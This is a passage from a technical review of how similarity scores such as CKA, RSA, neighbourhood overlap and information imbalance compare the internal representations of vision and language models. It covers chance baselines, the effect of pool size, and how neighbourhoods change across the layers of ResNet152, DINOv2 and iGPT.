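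The second test compared a vector of independent, normally distributed numbers with a shorter vector containing only some of them. With 100 numbers in the full vector, all four scores gave usable results. With 100,000, CKA was close to 1 even when the shorter vector contained only a small fraction of the numbers, while the other scores still distinguished small fractions from large ones.

CKA fails here because the diagonal of its table of dot products, which holds each point's product with itself, outweighs the rest. With 100,000 independent numbers per point, the dot product of a point with itself is around 100,000, while that of two different points is typically around 300, positive or negative. For 2,500 points, the diagonal makes up 98% of the table's sum of squares, so any two such tables look alike, whether or not the spaces are related. With 100 numbers per point, the diagonal's share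 is only 4%. RSA leaves the diagonal out, which probably protects it from this problem.

The numbers in a real representation depend on one another, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Acevedo and colleagues still suspect it in their data on translations. When they joined the vectors of 20 tokens into one vector of 143,360 numbers, CKA was very high between the English and Italian sentences in the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, but overlap and imbalance did not show this similarity. Joining all the patch vectors of a layer in a vision model carries the same risk.

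Of the two neighbour scores, imbalance was more sensitive when the vectors had few numbers in common, and overlap was more sensitive when they had many. This makes sense because a weak relation can move a neighbour from the middle of the ranking to the first quarter without bringing it near the top ten. When the relation is strong, the average rank is already small, and lowering it from 10 to 2 among 2,500 points changes the imbalance by less than 0.01.

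In the test with 100,000 numbers, the imbalance also differed little between the two directions, even though one vector contained everything in the other and more. Similar values in both directions are therefore weak evidence that two high-dimensional layers hold equal amounts of information.

The evidence for information imbalance comes largely from people who developed or use it. Alessandro Laio co-authored both the paper that introduced the score and these tests, and Mahaut and Baroni also co-authored the tests.

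### Which agreement implies which

*From Plato to Aristotle* orders the possible kinds of agreement by strength. One kind is stronger than another if any two spaces that agree in the first way must also agree in the second. In this table, each row implies all the rows below it:

| What the two spaces have in common | Score that is 1 exactly in this case |
|---|---|
| all distances | |
| all distances, apart from a common factor | CKA |
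| all squared distances, apart from a common factor and an added constant | Pearson correlation of the squared distances |
| the order of all distances | RSA with Spearman correlation |
| for each image, the order of all other images | |
| for each image, the set of its k nearest neighbours | overlap |
| the groups of images connected through neighbour lists | |

An example shows how the fourth and fifth rows differ. Suppose one model places two geese at 0 and 1 on a line and two cars at 100 and 102, while another places the geese at 0 and 2 and the cars at 100 and 101. For each image, the other three are in the same order of distance in both models. But the order of all the distances together differs, because the geese are the closest pair in the first model and the cars are the closest pair in the second.

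A perfect overlap doesn't show whether two layers agree in any of the ways listed higher in the table. If B stretches all the distances in A unevenly but keeps their order, the neighbour lists stay identical, but CKA can fall, in extreme cases almost to 0. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns the top row, predicts a high overlap, but a high overlap doesn't establish the hypothesis, because models that agreed only on neighbours would also have one.

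Information imbalance fits into the same order. It reaches its minimum exactly when every image has the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, which means full overlap at k = 1. Agreement on the nearest neighbour neither implies nor follows from agreement on the ten nearest, since two lists can contain the same ten images but rank a different one first. Above its minimum, the imbalance depends on the complete ranking in the predicted space.

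One criterion outside this sequence compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the images with the smallest possible total length of links. Two spaces can have the same tree but different neighbour lists, or the reverse. In practice the two criteria overlap a good deal, because the tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour. In comparisons of vision and language models, *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links that two models shared.

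The implications hold only for exact agreement, which real models never reach. A CKA of 1 guarantees identical neighbours, but a CKA of 0.99 does not. According to an approximation in the same paper, a random disturbance of the squared distances one-tenth as large as their overall spread lowers CKA by only about 0.005. The tenth and eleventh neighbours typically differ in squared distance by just a few per cent, so a disturbance of that size can reorder many neighbours. Two layers can therefore have a high CKA and a low overlap, as in the extreme example of dark and light images, so neither score can replace the other.

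### Tests on real models

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity scores on six tests where there is some reason to expect a particular answer. For vision, it used classifiers from three families (ResNet, VGG and ViT) and two image collections. In two of the tests, the models differed only in the random seed used for training, and a good score should be lower for pairs that differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three more tests used groups of models trained with different proportions of random labels, different misleading shortcuts in the images, or different amounts of image augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Models from the same group should be more similar than models from different groups. The last test compares layers within a single model, which should be less similar the farther apart they are.

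Jaccard similarity with k = 10 ranked best overall in the benchmark's vision tests, though few researchers use it. CKA came eighth, and RSA did not stand out. CKA came first in the language model tests, so the benchmark supports neighbour scores for images but not as a general rule.

The results for one of the models, ResNet18 on a collection of 100 ImageNet classes, are less one-sided:

| Test | Jaccard | CKA | RSA |
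|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Random labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Distance between layers | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Higher is better in every row. The first two rows and the last show correlations with the expected pattern. The other rows show how cleanly the score separates the groups, with 1 for perfect separation.

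The last row is the most relevant to a study of processing stages, because all the other tests use only the final hidden layer. In this row, Jaccard similarity did worse than CKA and RSA. It is hard to say how much this means, because six other scores, including some that don't use neighbours, also got exactly 0.55, which suggests a peculiarity of these layers. The researchers included only the last six layers and had to bring them to a common resolution before comparing them. Still, the good overall result for Jaccard similarity is mainly evidence about final layers.

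Klabunde and colleagues also tested a score that accounts for the order of the shared neighbours. For ResNet18, it did better than Jaccard similarity on differences in accuracy but worse on differences in predictions (−0.15 against 0.36), and it had no clear advantage in the other four tests. At least in this example, a score seems to lose little by ignoring the order.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, asked instead how well a score separates families of models. They took 35 vision models from six families, which differed in architecture and in whether the training used labels. For each score, they compared the similarity of models within a family with the similarity across families:

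$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average similarities, and the denominator measures how much individual values vary around those averages. By convention, a d′ above 2 counts as strong separation. RSA reached 3.95. The other three scores require first finding the best mapping from one model's numbers to the other's. Soft matching, which pairs up individual numbers, reached 3.59. Procrustes alignment, which allows rotations and reflections, reached 3.18, and linear predictivity, which allows any linear mapping, reached 2.33. Scores that allowed more flexible mappings separated the families less well, which is plausible because a flexible mapping can remove the differences between families.

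RSA did best here but was unremarkable in the vision tests of Klabunde and colleagues. These results are compatible because distinguishing a transformer from a convolutional network is a different task from distinguishing two copies of the same network trained with different labels. A high d′ also doesn't show which property of the representations separates the families.

The benchmarks by Wu and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues both left out information imbalance, the score on which Mahaut and Baroni's comparison of layers depends. Wu and colleagues also left out all other neighbour scores and CKA, and they used only the second-to-last layer of each model. The main support for information imbalance is still the tests on artificial data and its use on language models. Calculating the overlap from the same representations would be a quick check, because a difference between two models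 that appears in both scores is less likely to be an artefact of either.

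## Separating agreement from chance and from the size of the image set

To interpret the overlap between two layers, one has to know what it would be by chance, which depends on k, on the number of images and on how the researcher chose the layers. With 10,000 images and a k of 10, an overlap of 0.1 is a hundred times what one would expect from two unrelated layers. With a k of 1,000, unrelated layers would reach the same value. Even a score far above chance can change as the number of images grows.

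### How high unrelated layers score

For neighbourhood overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), or practically k/n. With ten neighbours, this is about 0.01 in a pool of 1,024 images and 0.00001 in a pool of a million. It is the same for every layer of every model. *Back into Plato's Cave* gives a correction that moves chance level to 0 and leaves perfect agreement at 1:

$$\tilde s = \frac{s - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

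At k = 10, the correction lowers a score by at most 0.009 in the pool of 1,024 images and by less than 0.0001 in pools of 100,000 or more. Chance therefore has little effect on overlap when k is a small fraction of the pool.

Information imbalance has a chance level of 1 in a pool of any size. Without strong hubs, random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.58/√n for n images, or 0.006 for 10,000 images. When Mahaut and Baroni predicted a late layer of DINOv2 from an early layer of iGPT, the imbalance was 0.92, which is clearly different from chance but indicates a very weak relation.

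The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer. According to a classical result that *From Plato to Aristotle* applies to neural networks, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1}$$

where P is a layer's effective dimension. P equals D if the images vary equally in D directions, and it is lower if a few directions dominate. In a pool of 1,024 images, chance level is 0.02 for two layers with an effective dimension of 20 and 0.20 for two layers with 200. For data like those in the test by Acevedo and colleagues with 2,500 points and 100,000 numbers per point, it would be about 0.98. Larger models often have longer vectors and a higher effective dimension, so CKA can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common.

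### Shuffling the images

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate chance by shuffling, which works for any score and needs no formula. The researcher leaves space A unchanged and reassigns the representations in B to the images at random, so the goose in A may now be paired with a teapot in B. Each space keeps its distances, hubs and effective dimension, and only the link between the two spaces is lost. The researcher repeats the shuffle a few hundred times and computes the score after each one. These scores form the null distribution, the values to expect if the two spaces were unrelated.

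With K shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}\}}{K+1}$$

so 200 shuffles can give a p-value of 0.005 at the lowest. (For information imbalance, one counts the scores that are at least as low.) Gröger and colleagues also compute a calibrated score. They take the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, set everything below it to 0 and stretch the rest so that perfect agreement stays at 1:

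$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.40. On artificial data with no relation, the method reported a relation in at most 5% of cases, as intended.

If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, it has to compare that score with the highest score over all pairs after shuffling. A model with 24 layers and one with 40 have 960 pairs, and the highest of 960 chance scores is above their average. In simulations where every layer was pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found a higher maximum for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. To correct for this, they apply the same shuffle to all layers of B, score every pair again and keep the maximum. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their chance scores rise and fall together, and a separate shuffle for each layer would remove that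 correlation.

A score above the null distribution shows that two spaces are related, but the relation may be trivial. In the earlier calculation, for example, the ten shared hubs produced an overlap of 8% by themselves. Shuffling matches the hubs of A with ordinary images in B, so the shuffled overlap drops to k/(n − 1) and the 8% looks significant. To check for this, one can compare each image's list in A with the list of a different, randomly chosen image in B, without relabelling the images in the lists. In the example, this overlap is also 8%, so the hubs account for all of the agreement.

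Classes have a similar effect. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes interchangeable images, and that grouped images need a restricted shuffle, for instance within each group. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 classes of 20 images, and two models recognise every class but arrange the images within each class independently. At k = 10, both models draw all their neighbours from the 19 other images in the query's class, so the expected overlap is 10/19, or 0.53. The chance level would be 0.0005 under a full shuffle but 0.53 under a shuffle within classes. Vision models overlap by 0.73 to 0.82 in ImageNet pools with twenty photographs per class, which is well above 0.53, but much of that overlap could come from the classes alone.

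### Does CKA still grow after calibration?

Gröger and colleagues used calibration to re-examine the claim by Huh and colleagues that models become more alike as they become more capable. They compared 17 vision models with 12 language models on 1,024 images with captions, took the highest score over all pairs of layers and correlated these scores with the language models' ability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, both of which depend on the whole arrangement of images. The correlation for neighbour overlap at k = 10 stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models converge on which images are near each other, but that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement converges.

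*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold for the maximum is close to the highest chance level of any layer pair, and that pair may not be the one with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.44. A larger model reaches 0.55, but another of its layers has a high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.25. Its calibrated score is 0.40, so it appears less similar than the small model. Overlap hardly has this problem because its chance level is the same for all layers.

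The paper tests this on four families of language models. The trend in the table is the correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, while in Pythia the raw score grew faster. When the researchers used the middle or last layer instead of the best pair, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any of the four families. The trend in overlap never changed by more than 0.06.

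The loss of the CKA trend depends on the procedure, so it is weak evidence against convergence in the overall arrangement. These results are also weak evidence for convergence, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each and two predictions that the researchers recorded in advance failed. They expected calibration to lower the trend for Pythia, but it did not. For LLaMA-1, calibration reversed the trend even when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, so a threshold from the wrong layer can't fully explain the LLaMA-1 result.

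Preprocessing had an even larger effect in the middle layers of BLOOMZ. Overlap there rose with model size (a trend of 0.84) when the researchers capped extreme values as Huh and colleagues did, but fell (−0.92) when they only scaled the vectors to length one. A trend in neighbour overlap can thus pass the test against chance and still depend on how a study treats a few extreme coordinates.

### The same models in a larger pool

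Chance can't explain why the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell when *Back into Plato's Cave* enlarged the pool. The researchers took 1,024 images and their captions as queries and searched for neighbours in pools of up to 15 million image-caption pairs, using a DINOv2 model for the images and the language model OpenLLaMA for the captions. From the original pool to the largest, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Models of the same kind still shared many neighbours in the large pools, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. These pairs included two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and DINOv2 with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

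An overlap of 0.008 in the largest pool is still about 12,000 times chance level. (The paper gives a factor of about 800, which would fit a pool of one million.) However, the two models share only about one neighbour for every twelve queries. The paper argues that the ratio to chance is therefore a poor measure of convergence, since identical representations would have identical neighbours in a pool of any size. Most of the remaining matches it prints from the larger pools are near-duplicates that deduplication missed.

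The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the fall. It persisted when they searched again for the best pair of layers at each pool size and corrected for the effect of the search. It also persisted when they replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words, although the longer descriptions raised the overlap at every pool size.

The overlap remained stable, however, when they set k to n/100, so that the list always contained the nearest 1% of the pool. If the pool is a random sample of a larger collection, the nearest 1% occupy about the same region around the query whatever the pool's size, and a larger pool just fills that region more densely. The overlap therefore estimates how much of the region in A also belongs to the region in B, regardless of pool size.

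In a pool of a million images, this region contains 10,000. If the pool is divided into 1,000 classes of equal size, that is as many images as ten whole classes. Overlap at k = n/100 therefore measures coarse structure, since two models can agree well just by placing birds near other birds, even if they order the species and the individual photographs differently.

Ten neighbours in a pool of 1,024 are also about 1% of the pool, so the original test by Huh and colleagues measured coarse structure too. In the pool of a million, overlap rose with language ability at k = n/100 but not at k = 10. *Back into Plato's Cave* makes the same point about Gröger and colleagues, whose "local" neighbourhoods are the nearest 1% of a small pool.

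### Missing fine agreement or shorter distances?

*Back into Plato's Cave* interprets the fall as a sign that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the fall to the fact that ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger pool.

The paper's argument rests on what it calls the crossing law. In model A, an image's k nearest neighbours lie within a boundary around that image. In model B, some of these neighbours fall outside the boundary and other images take their places. The law relates the expected loss of overlap to the number of images that cross the boundary. When the image set grows and k stays the same, the boundary moves closer to the image, so the comparison depends on smaller differences in distance.

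Suppose that models A and B agree on every distance to within 0.05. In a small pool, a query's ten nearest neighbours in A are at distances between 0.30 and 0.50, with only a few other images just beyond, so only the last few neighbours can differ in B. A pool a thousand times larger may contain hundreds of images between 0.30 and 0.35. Differences of up to 0.05 then determine which ten are nearest, and the overlap falls sharply even though neither model has changed.

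The paper measured overlap in pools of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Each time the pool doubled, the overlap at k = 10 typically fell by about a third between a vision model and a language model and by about 14% between two vision models. It fell by less than 1% between two Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. Chance overlap would fall by half. Scores were much more stable when k was kept at the same fraction of the pool size. The typical overlap at k = 100 was within 4% of the overlap at k = 10 in a pool a tenth of the size, though scores at k = 1 differed by up to 19%.

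Larger image sets do not always produce the moderate fall in agreement between vision models. On ImageNet, *Back into Plato's Cave* found no fall between 1,000 and 49,000 images, probably because the larger sets contained more images of each query's class.

The two interpretations are largely compatible. The crossing law explains why a larger pool is a stricter test, but a stricter test lowers the score only if the models disagree at short distances. The Pythia pairs had almost the same overlap at every pool size, so a larger pool does not always lower the score. The steep fall between vision and language models is therefore evidence that their arrangements differ at short distances.

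A disagreement of the same size at all distances would also produce this fall, so the fall alone does not show that coarse and fine structure follow different principles. *Back into Plato's Cave* bases that claim on other tests with ImageNet. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the level between two vision models when measured by CKA, which depends largely on a few dominant directions. It reached only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA, which depends on the complete order of distances.

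The crossing law follows mathematically from stated assumptions, but it also needs more testing. The researchers cancelled a planned test of its predictions on real models because none of their methods for estimating the required quantities passed a preliminary check. How much of the fall comes from scale is still unknown.

### Spanning trees

Gröger and colleagues contrast overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which covers all pairs of images and depends on their distances. If the two scores behave differently, either property could be the reason. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a score that covers the whole pool of images but ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree of each space, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the images. The score is the share of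 links that the two trees have in common.

The tree-overlap analysis used the same 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images as Gröger and colleagues, with 500 shuffles. Tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally grew with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They weighted each common neighbour or link by how closely its relative distance matched between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference reduces the weight to 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and to 35% for trees. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. It is more informative that the score grew less with model size as the requirement became stricter. They conclude that models converge on the relations between images,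 both locally and across the whole pool, but much less on the distances.

The trees add less evidence about the whole pool than this suggests, because links between images and their nearest neighbours make up at least half of every tree. In the pairs of vision and language models that *From Plato to Aristotle* examined, these links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap at k = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

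The remaining links join separate groups of images, so they contain the information about the larger arrangement. At the middle layer, 93% of model pairs shared more of these links than expected by chance, and at the last layer all pairs did. The trees therefore support some agreement beyond nearest neighbours, but whether it grows with model size is unresolved.

### What a study should report

A study should state n and give scores for several values of k, because each overlap score measures agreement at only one fraction of the pool. With 10,000 images, k = 1, 10 and 100 cover the nearest 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. A study with 10,000 images should use a k of about 98 to compare its results with those of Huh and colleagues, who used 10 neighbours among 1,024 images. The printed lists and the scores of Mahaut and Baroni are well matched because both concern roughly the nearest 0.01%. The lists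 show nine images out of 100,000, and information imbalance starts from the nearest of 10,000.

Researchers should also report a null distribution and state exactly what they shuffled to produce it. If the pool contains many images per class, shuffling within classes tests whether the models agree on more than the classes. Studies that test many pairs of layers need a correction for the number of tests. With 960 unrelated pairs and a 5% threshold, about 48 would appear significant by chance.

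Comparing repeated samples shows how much a score depends on the particular images. Mahaut and Baroni drew ten samples at each of several sizes and calculated the information imbalance between layers of the same model. The standard deviation across samples fell sharply at first and levelled off at about 10,000 images, the number they then used. This supports their choice, but variation from random sampling normally keeps shrinking as samples grow. The plateau therefore suggests another source of variation, which they do not identify. The average score could also still be changing with sample size after the standard deviation levels off.

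They used the same approach to check whether ConvNeXt's irregular changes from layer to layer came from having too few images. ConvNeXt was the least smooth model at every sample size, and sample size had stopped affecting smoothness by 100,000 images, so a small sample is an unlikely cause.

Researchers should draw such samples without replacement. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws with replacement, so about 63% of the images in a bootstrap sample have an exact copy in the same sample. Like duplicates in the pool, these copies inflate the agreement between models.

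Finally, researchers should fix the preprocessing and the rule for choosing layers before they see any scores. Choosing layers by relative depth avoids searching over layer pairs, which inflates the maximum score. Mahaut and Baroni focus on one early, one middle and one late layer of each model, but they chose these layers after judging by eye that they represented the overall pattern. Readers can check that judgement against the paper's full layer-by-layer comparison.

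## Following one model from its first layer to its last

Within a single model, neighbour scores show how an image's neighbourhood changes from the pixels to the output. Doimo and colleagues describe this with three curves plotted against depth. Each curve measures something different, so one can be almost flat where another rises steeply.

The first curve shows the overlap between each layer's nearest neighbours and the next layer's, which measures how fast neighbourhoods change. It can't distinguish a layer that brings in new neighbours from one that brings back old ones, since both can have the same overlap.

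The second curve shows each layer's overlap with the output, which measures how much of the final arrangement already exists at that layer. This overlap can also stay low because the output itself is unusual. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers with some wrong labels. Large networks that started from different random parameters developed almost equivalent hidden layers, but the wrong labels made their outputs differ.

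The third curve compares neighbours with class labels instead of another layer. It is the average share of an image's k neighbours that belong to its own class:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\{j \in N_k(i) : y_j = y_i\}|}{k}$$

Here y_i is the class of image i. If a layer ordered the images at random, the class share would equal the proportion of same-class images in the pool. For 300 classes of 300 images each, that is 299/89,999, or 0.003.

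A layer can have a high class share but a low overlap with the output. Suppose that, in the same pool, the layer's lists of 30 and the output's lists of 30 are drawn independently from images of the query's class. The class share is then 1 in both, but their overlap is only 30/299, or 0.10.

### ResNet152

Doimo and colleagues calculated all three curves for ResNet152, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs and 30 neighbours per image. After the first layer, an image keeps only about 20% of the neighbours it had when images were compared by their pixels. From there to layer 142, adjacent layers share about 95% of their neighbours, but the small changes add up. In the middle of the network, 20 to 30 layers replace half of an image's neighbours, and after about layer 34 almost none of its neighbours from the input remain.

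All this change brings the neighbourhoods hardly any closer to their final form. Up to layer 142, the overlap with the output stays close to 0 and the class share reaches only 0.10, which means about 3 of an image's 30 neighbours belong to its own class. Over the next ten layers, the overlap rises to 0.73 and the class share to 0.72, or about 22 of the 30 neighbours. The network has begun to group images by class before this jump, since a class share of 0.10 is already 30 times chance level.

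Individual images vary widely around these averages. At layer 151, some images have almost no neighbours of their own class, while others have neighbours almost entirely from their own class. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which crystals form at some points in a liquid while the rest is still disordered.

Some of the jump may come from changes in the format of the representation. At layer 142, where the adjacent overlap drops to 0.55, the network also halves the height and width of its internal grid and doubles the number of values at each position. Neighbourhoods also change noticeably at the earlier points where the network does this.

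The overlap drops a second time near the output. The original paper places this drop at layer 151, with an overlap of 0.61. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) places it at the average pooling that follows, with an overlap of 0.31. The pooling has no learned parameters. It replaces the values at 49 grid positions with their average, which shortens the vector from 100,352 numbers to 2,048 and removes the effect of layout on the neighbours. Averaging over the grid at every layer might therefore have shown an earlier rise.

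Other networks show the same late rise as ResNet152. Doimo compared ten convolutional networks from several families, and in all of them the class share rose substantially only near the output. The rise tended to be later and more abrupt in deeper networks. It also depends on the task. When ResNet152 learned CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the rise was more gradual. For handwritten digits, the class share was already 0.78 in the pixels, so there was little left to sort by class.

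### Animals and artefacts before single classes

Class share can't show whether the network forms broader groups first, because all neighbours from other classes count the same, whether a dog's neighbour is a wolf or a teapot. Doimo and colleagues therefore also looked for dense groups of images without using the labels. They estimated the density around each image from the distance to its 30th neighbour. An image with a higher density than all its neighbours is the peak of a group, and every other image joins the group of its nearest neighbour with a higher density. If the dip in density between two peaks is so small that it could be chance variation in the sample, the two groups merge.

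The light and dark groups in the pixels merge into a single group within the first 34 layers. At layer 97, two large groups emerge, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. They still contain 97% of the images at layer 142, but then they break up. By layer 145 there are groups of arachnids, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles, and by layer 148 there are groups of birds, insects, ships and buildings, along with some single classes such as piggy banks. At layer 152 there is roughly one group per class.

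The division into animals and artefacts is imprecise. The adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the groups match the true categories, is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. It reached only 0.22 for animals and artefacts. If the two groups were equal in size, about 73% of the images would be in the right one, compared with 50% by chance. For the 300 classes, the index rose from 0 to 0.55 after layer 142.

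The index for animals and artefacts falls back to 0 at the end because hundreds of small groups cannot match a division into two. The broader categories are still visible in the positions of these groups, since groups of similar animals lie close together. When the researchers joined neighbouring groups step by step, the result resembled a family tree of the animal kingdom, with mammals on one side and most other animals on the other.

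### DINOv2, ViT and iGPT

Mahaut and Baroni used information imbalance instead of overlap to compare an early, a middle and a late layer of each model with all its other layers.

DINOv2 changes most steadily. Its imbalance relative to the early and late layers grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in between, while the middle layer has a wide zone of similar layers around it. ViT also changes smoothly, but its middle layers stay close to its late ones, and more than half of its imbalances are about 0. Values this low can still hide changes in the neighbour lists. (ConvNeXt's irregular changes are the exception.)

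In iGPT, the imbalance between any two layers is at most 0.15 in either direction. The layers farthest apart still differ most, but the differences are small compared with those in the other models. An imbalance of 0.15 means that an image's nearest neighbour in one layer has an average rank of 750 among 10,000 images in the other, so it typically stays fairly close but may drop out of the list of nearest neighbours.

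Tests that use class labels show a clear change in iGPT across its layers. A stable nearest neighbour is therefore not evidence that the model hardly processes its images. The neighbour can stay close for reasons unrelated to what the image depicts, such as a similar colour.

### Two photographs of the same class

Acevedo and colleagues built one such test from 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with each pair showing two different examples of the same class. They put the first photograph of every pair in one space and the second in another, with both spaces taken from the same layer. Then they calculated the information imbalance as if the two photographs in a pair were the same image.

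Suppose the first photographs include a spider whose nearest neighbour is a scorpion. The test finds where the scorpion's partner ranks among the neighbours of the spider's partner in the second set of photographs. If the layer places spiders near scorpions regardless of the photograph, the rank is low. If the first spider and scorpion were neighbours only because both were on sand, their partners may be far apart.

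Since it is arbitrary which photograph comes first, the researchers averaged the two directions. The imbalances can be converted into average ranks among the 999 other photographs:

| Model and layer | Imbalance | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, last layer | about 0.35 | 175 |
| iGPT, 42% of the way through | about 0.65 | 325 |
| iGPT, last layer | about 0.85 | 425 |
| Chance | 1 | 500 |

In DINOv2, the imbalance falls all the way to the last layer. In iGPT, it falls until 42% of the way through the network and then rises. Acevedo and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. DINOv2 learns a final representation for use in other tasks, whereas iGPT has to turn its representation back into pixels. The DINOv2 model here has about 300 million parameters, roughly a quarter as many as the one Mahaut and Baroni used, so the two DINOv2 results come from different networks.

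The pair test depends more than class share does on whether the layer arranges different classes consistently. A layer can have a class share of 1 by gathering each class into a tight group, even if it places the groups at random. An imbalance below 1 still doesn't prove that the layer has recognised the objects, because photographs of the same class often have similar backgrounds, such as water behind ships.

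### How iGPT gains and loses its classes

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured class share in three sizes of iGPT. They again used 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes and 30 neighbours, and averaged the vectors of all the pixels in each image.

| iGPT model | Parameters | Highest class share |
|---|---|---|
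| Small | 76 million | 0.15 |
| Medium | 455 million | 0.27 |
| Large | 1.4 billion | 0.35 |

Class share in all three iGPT models peaks at about 40% of the model's depth, close to the 42% in the pair test. In the largest model, class share rises and falls almost symmetrically around the peak. The photographs came from iGPT's training data, but its training used no labels, so it cannot have memorised the classes. iGPT's highest class share is less than half the 0.72 of ResNet152, which was trained on the class labels.

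The adjacent overlap is about 0.7 in the early layers, where class share is rising, and about 0.9 in most of the later ones, before dropping again in the last few. Smaller versions of iGPT have lower values, as expected, because a network with 24 layers has to make larger changes at each layer than one with 48 to produce the same total change. Adjacent overlap is therefore hard to compare between models unless they have similar numbers of layers.

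Overlaps of 0.7 can be consistent with the low imbalances in iGPT. A neighbour that falls from 25th to 200th place no longer contributes to the overlap, although it has barely moved in a pool of 90,000. Mahaut and Baroni's pool also contains few images of most queries' own classes, so grouping images more by class changes the neighbours less there.

Linear probes give a separate check on the loss of class information. Mahaut and Baroni trained them on three other image collections. Probe accuracy began to fall about halfway through iGPT, while it kept improving with depth in the other models. The later layers of iGPT thus move same-class images out of the neighbour lists and also make the classes harder for a linear classifier to separate.

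Valeriani and colleagues found that class share peaks where intrinsic dimension reaches a low point. In the largest iGPT, the intrinsic dimension rises to 32 in the early layers and falls to about 22 at 40% depth, before a second, shallower peak. The researchers compare the model to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They suggest using the low point to find the layer with the most class information when no labels are available. They saw a similar relation in protein models. However, finding the two together doesn't show that a low dimension causes images to group by class.

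### Gradual or sudden?

Much of the apparent contrast between ResNet152's sudden change and DINOv2's gradual one comes from comparing different curves. Suppose each step replaces 5% of a list of 30 neighbours, or 1.5 neighbours, so the adjacent overlap is 0.95. If every replacement removed an image of another class and added one of the query's own, the class share would rise from 0.10 to 0.72 in about 12 steps. If the replacements had nothing to do with class, the share would stay the same after any number of steps.

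For most of its depth, ResNet152 is close to the second case. Its neighbourhoods change constantly, but few of the changes bring in images of the same class. Near the end, the neighbourhoods change faster and a larger share of the changes bring in images of the same class, so all three curves move at once.

Scores that take larger distances into account change more gradually across the layers of the same network. Doimo and colleagues found that the CKA between each layer and the output rises steadily from the early layers onwards. They attribute this to the broad categories, which the middle layers already separate and the output preserves. Neighbourhood overlap with the output rises late, because it requires an image to have the same individual neighbours in both layers. When they used the version of CKA that counts only close pairs, the rise became sharper the closer the pairs had to be.

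The choice of measure explains only part of the difference. Doimo also looked for dense groups in a ViT and found that they formed in the same order, from broad to narrow, but more gradually and from the middle of the network onwards. This suggests that a transformer can do gradually, over half its depth, what a convolutional classifier does in its last few layers. Finding out how much of the contrast between DINOv2 and ResNet152 is real would require plotting all three curves for both networks, with the same images and the same way of making vectors.

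### Residual connections

Both ResNet152 and the transformers have residual connections, also called skip connections, which carry a layer's input past its calculation and add it to the result. If h is the representation before a block of layers and f is what the block calculates, the next representation is

$$h'(x) = h(x) + f(h(x)) .$$

A block that calculates nothing leaves the neighbours unchanged, so adjacent overlap should be high whenever f makes only small changes. Overlap depends on how much f changes the differences between images. For example, if f adds the same vector to every image, all Euclidean neighbours stay the same, however long that vector is.

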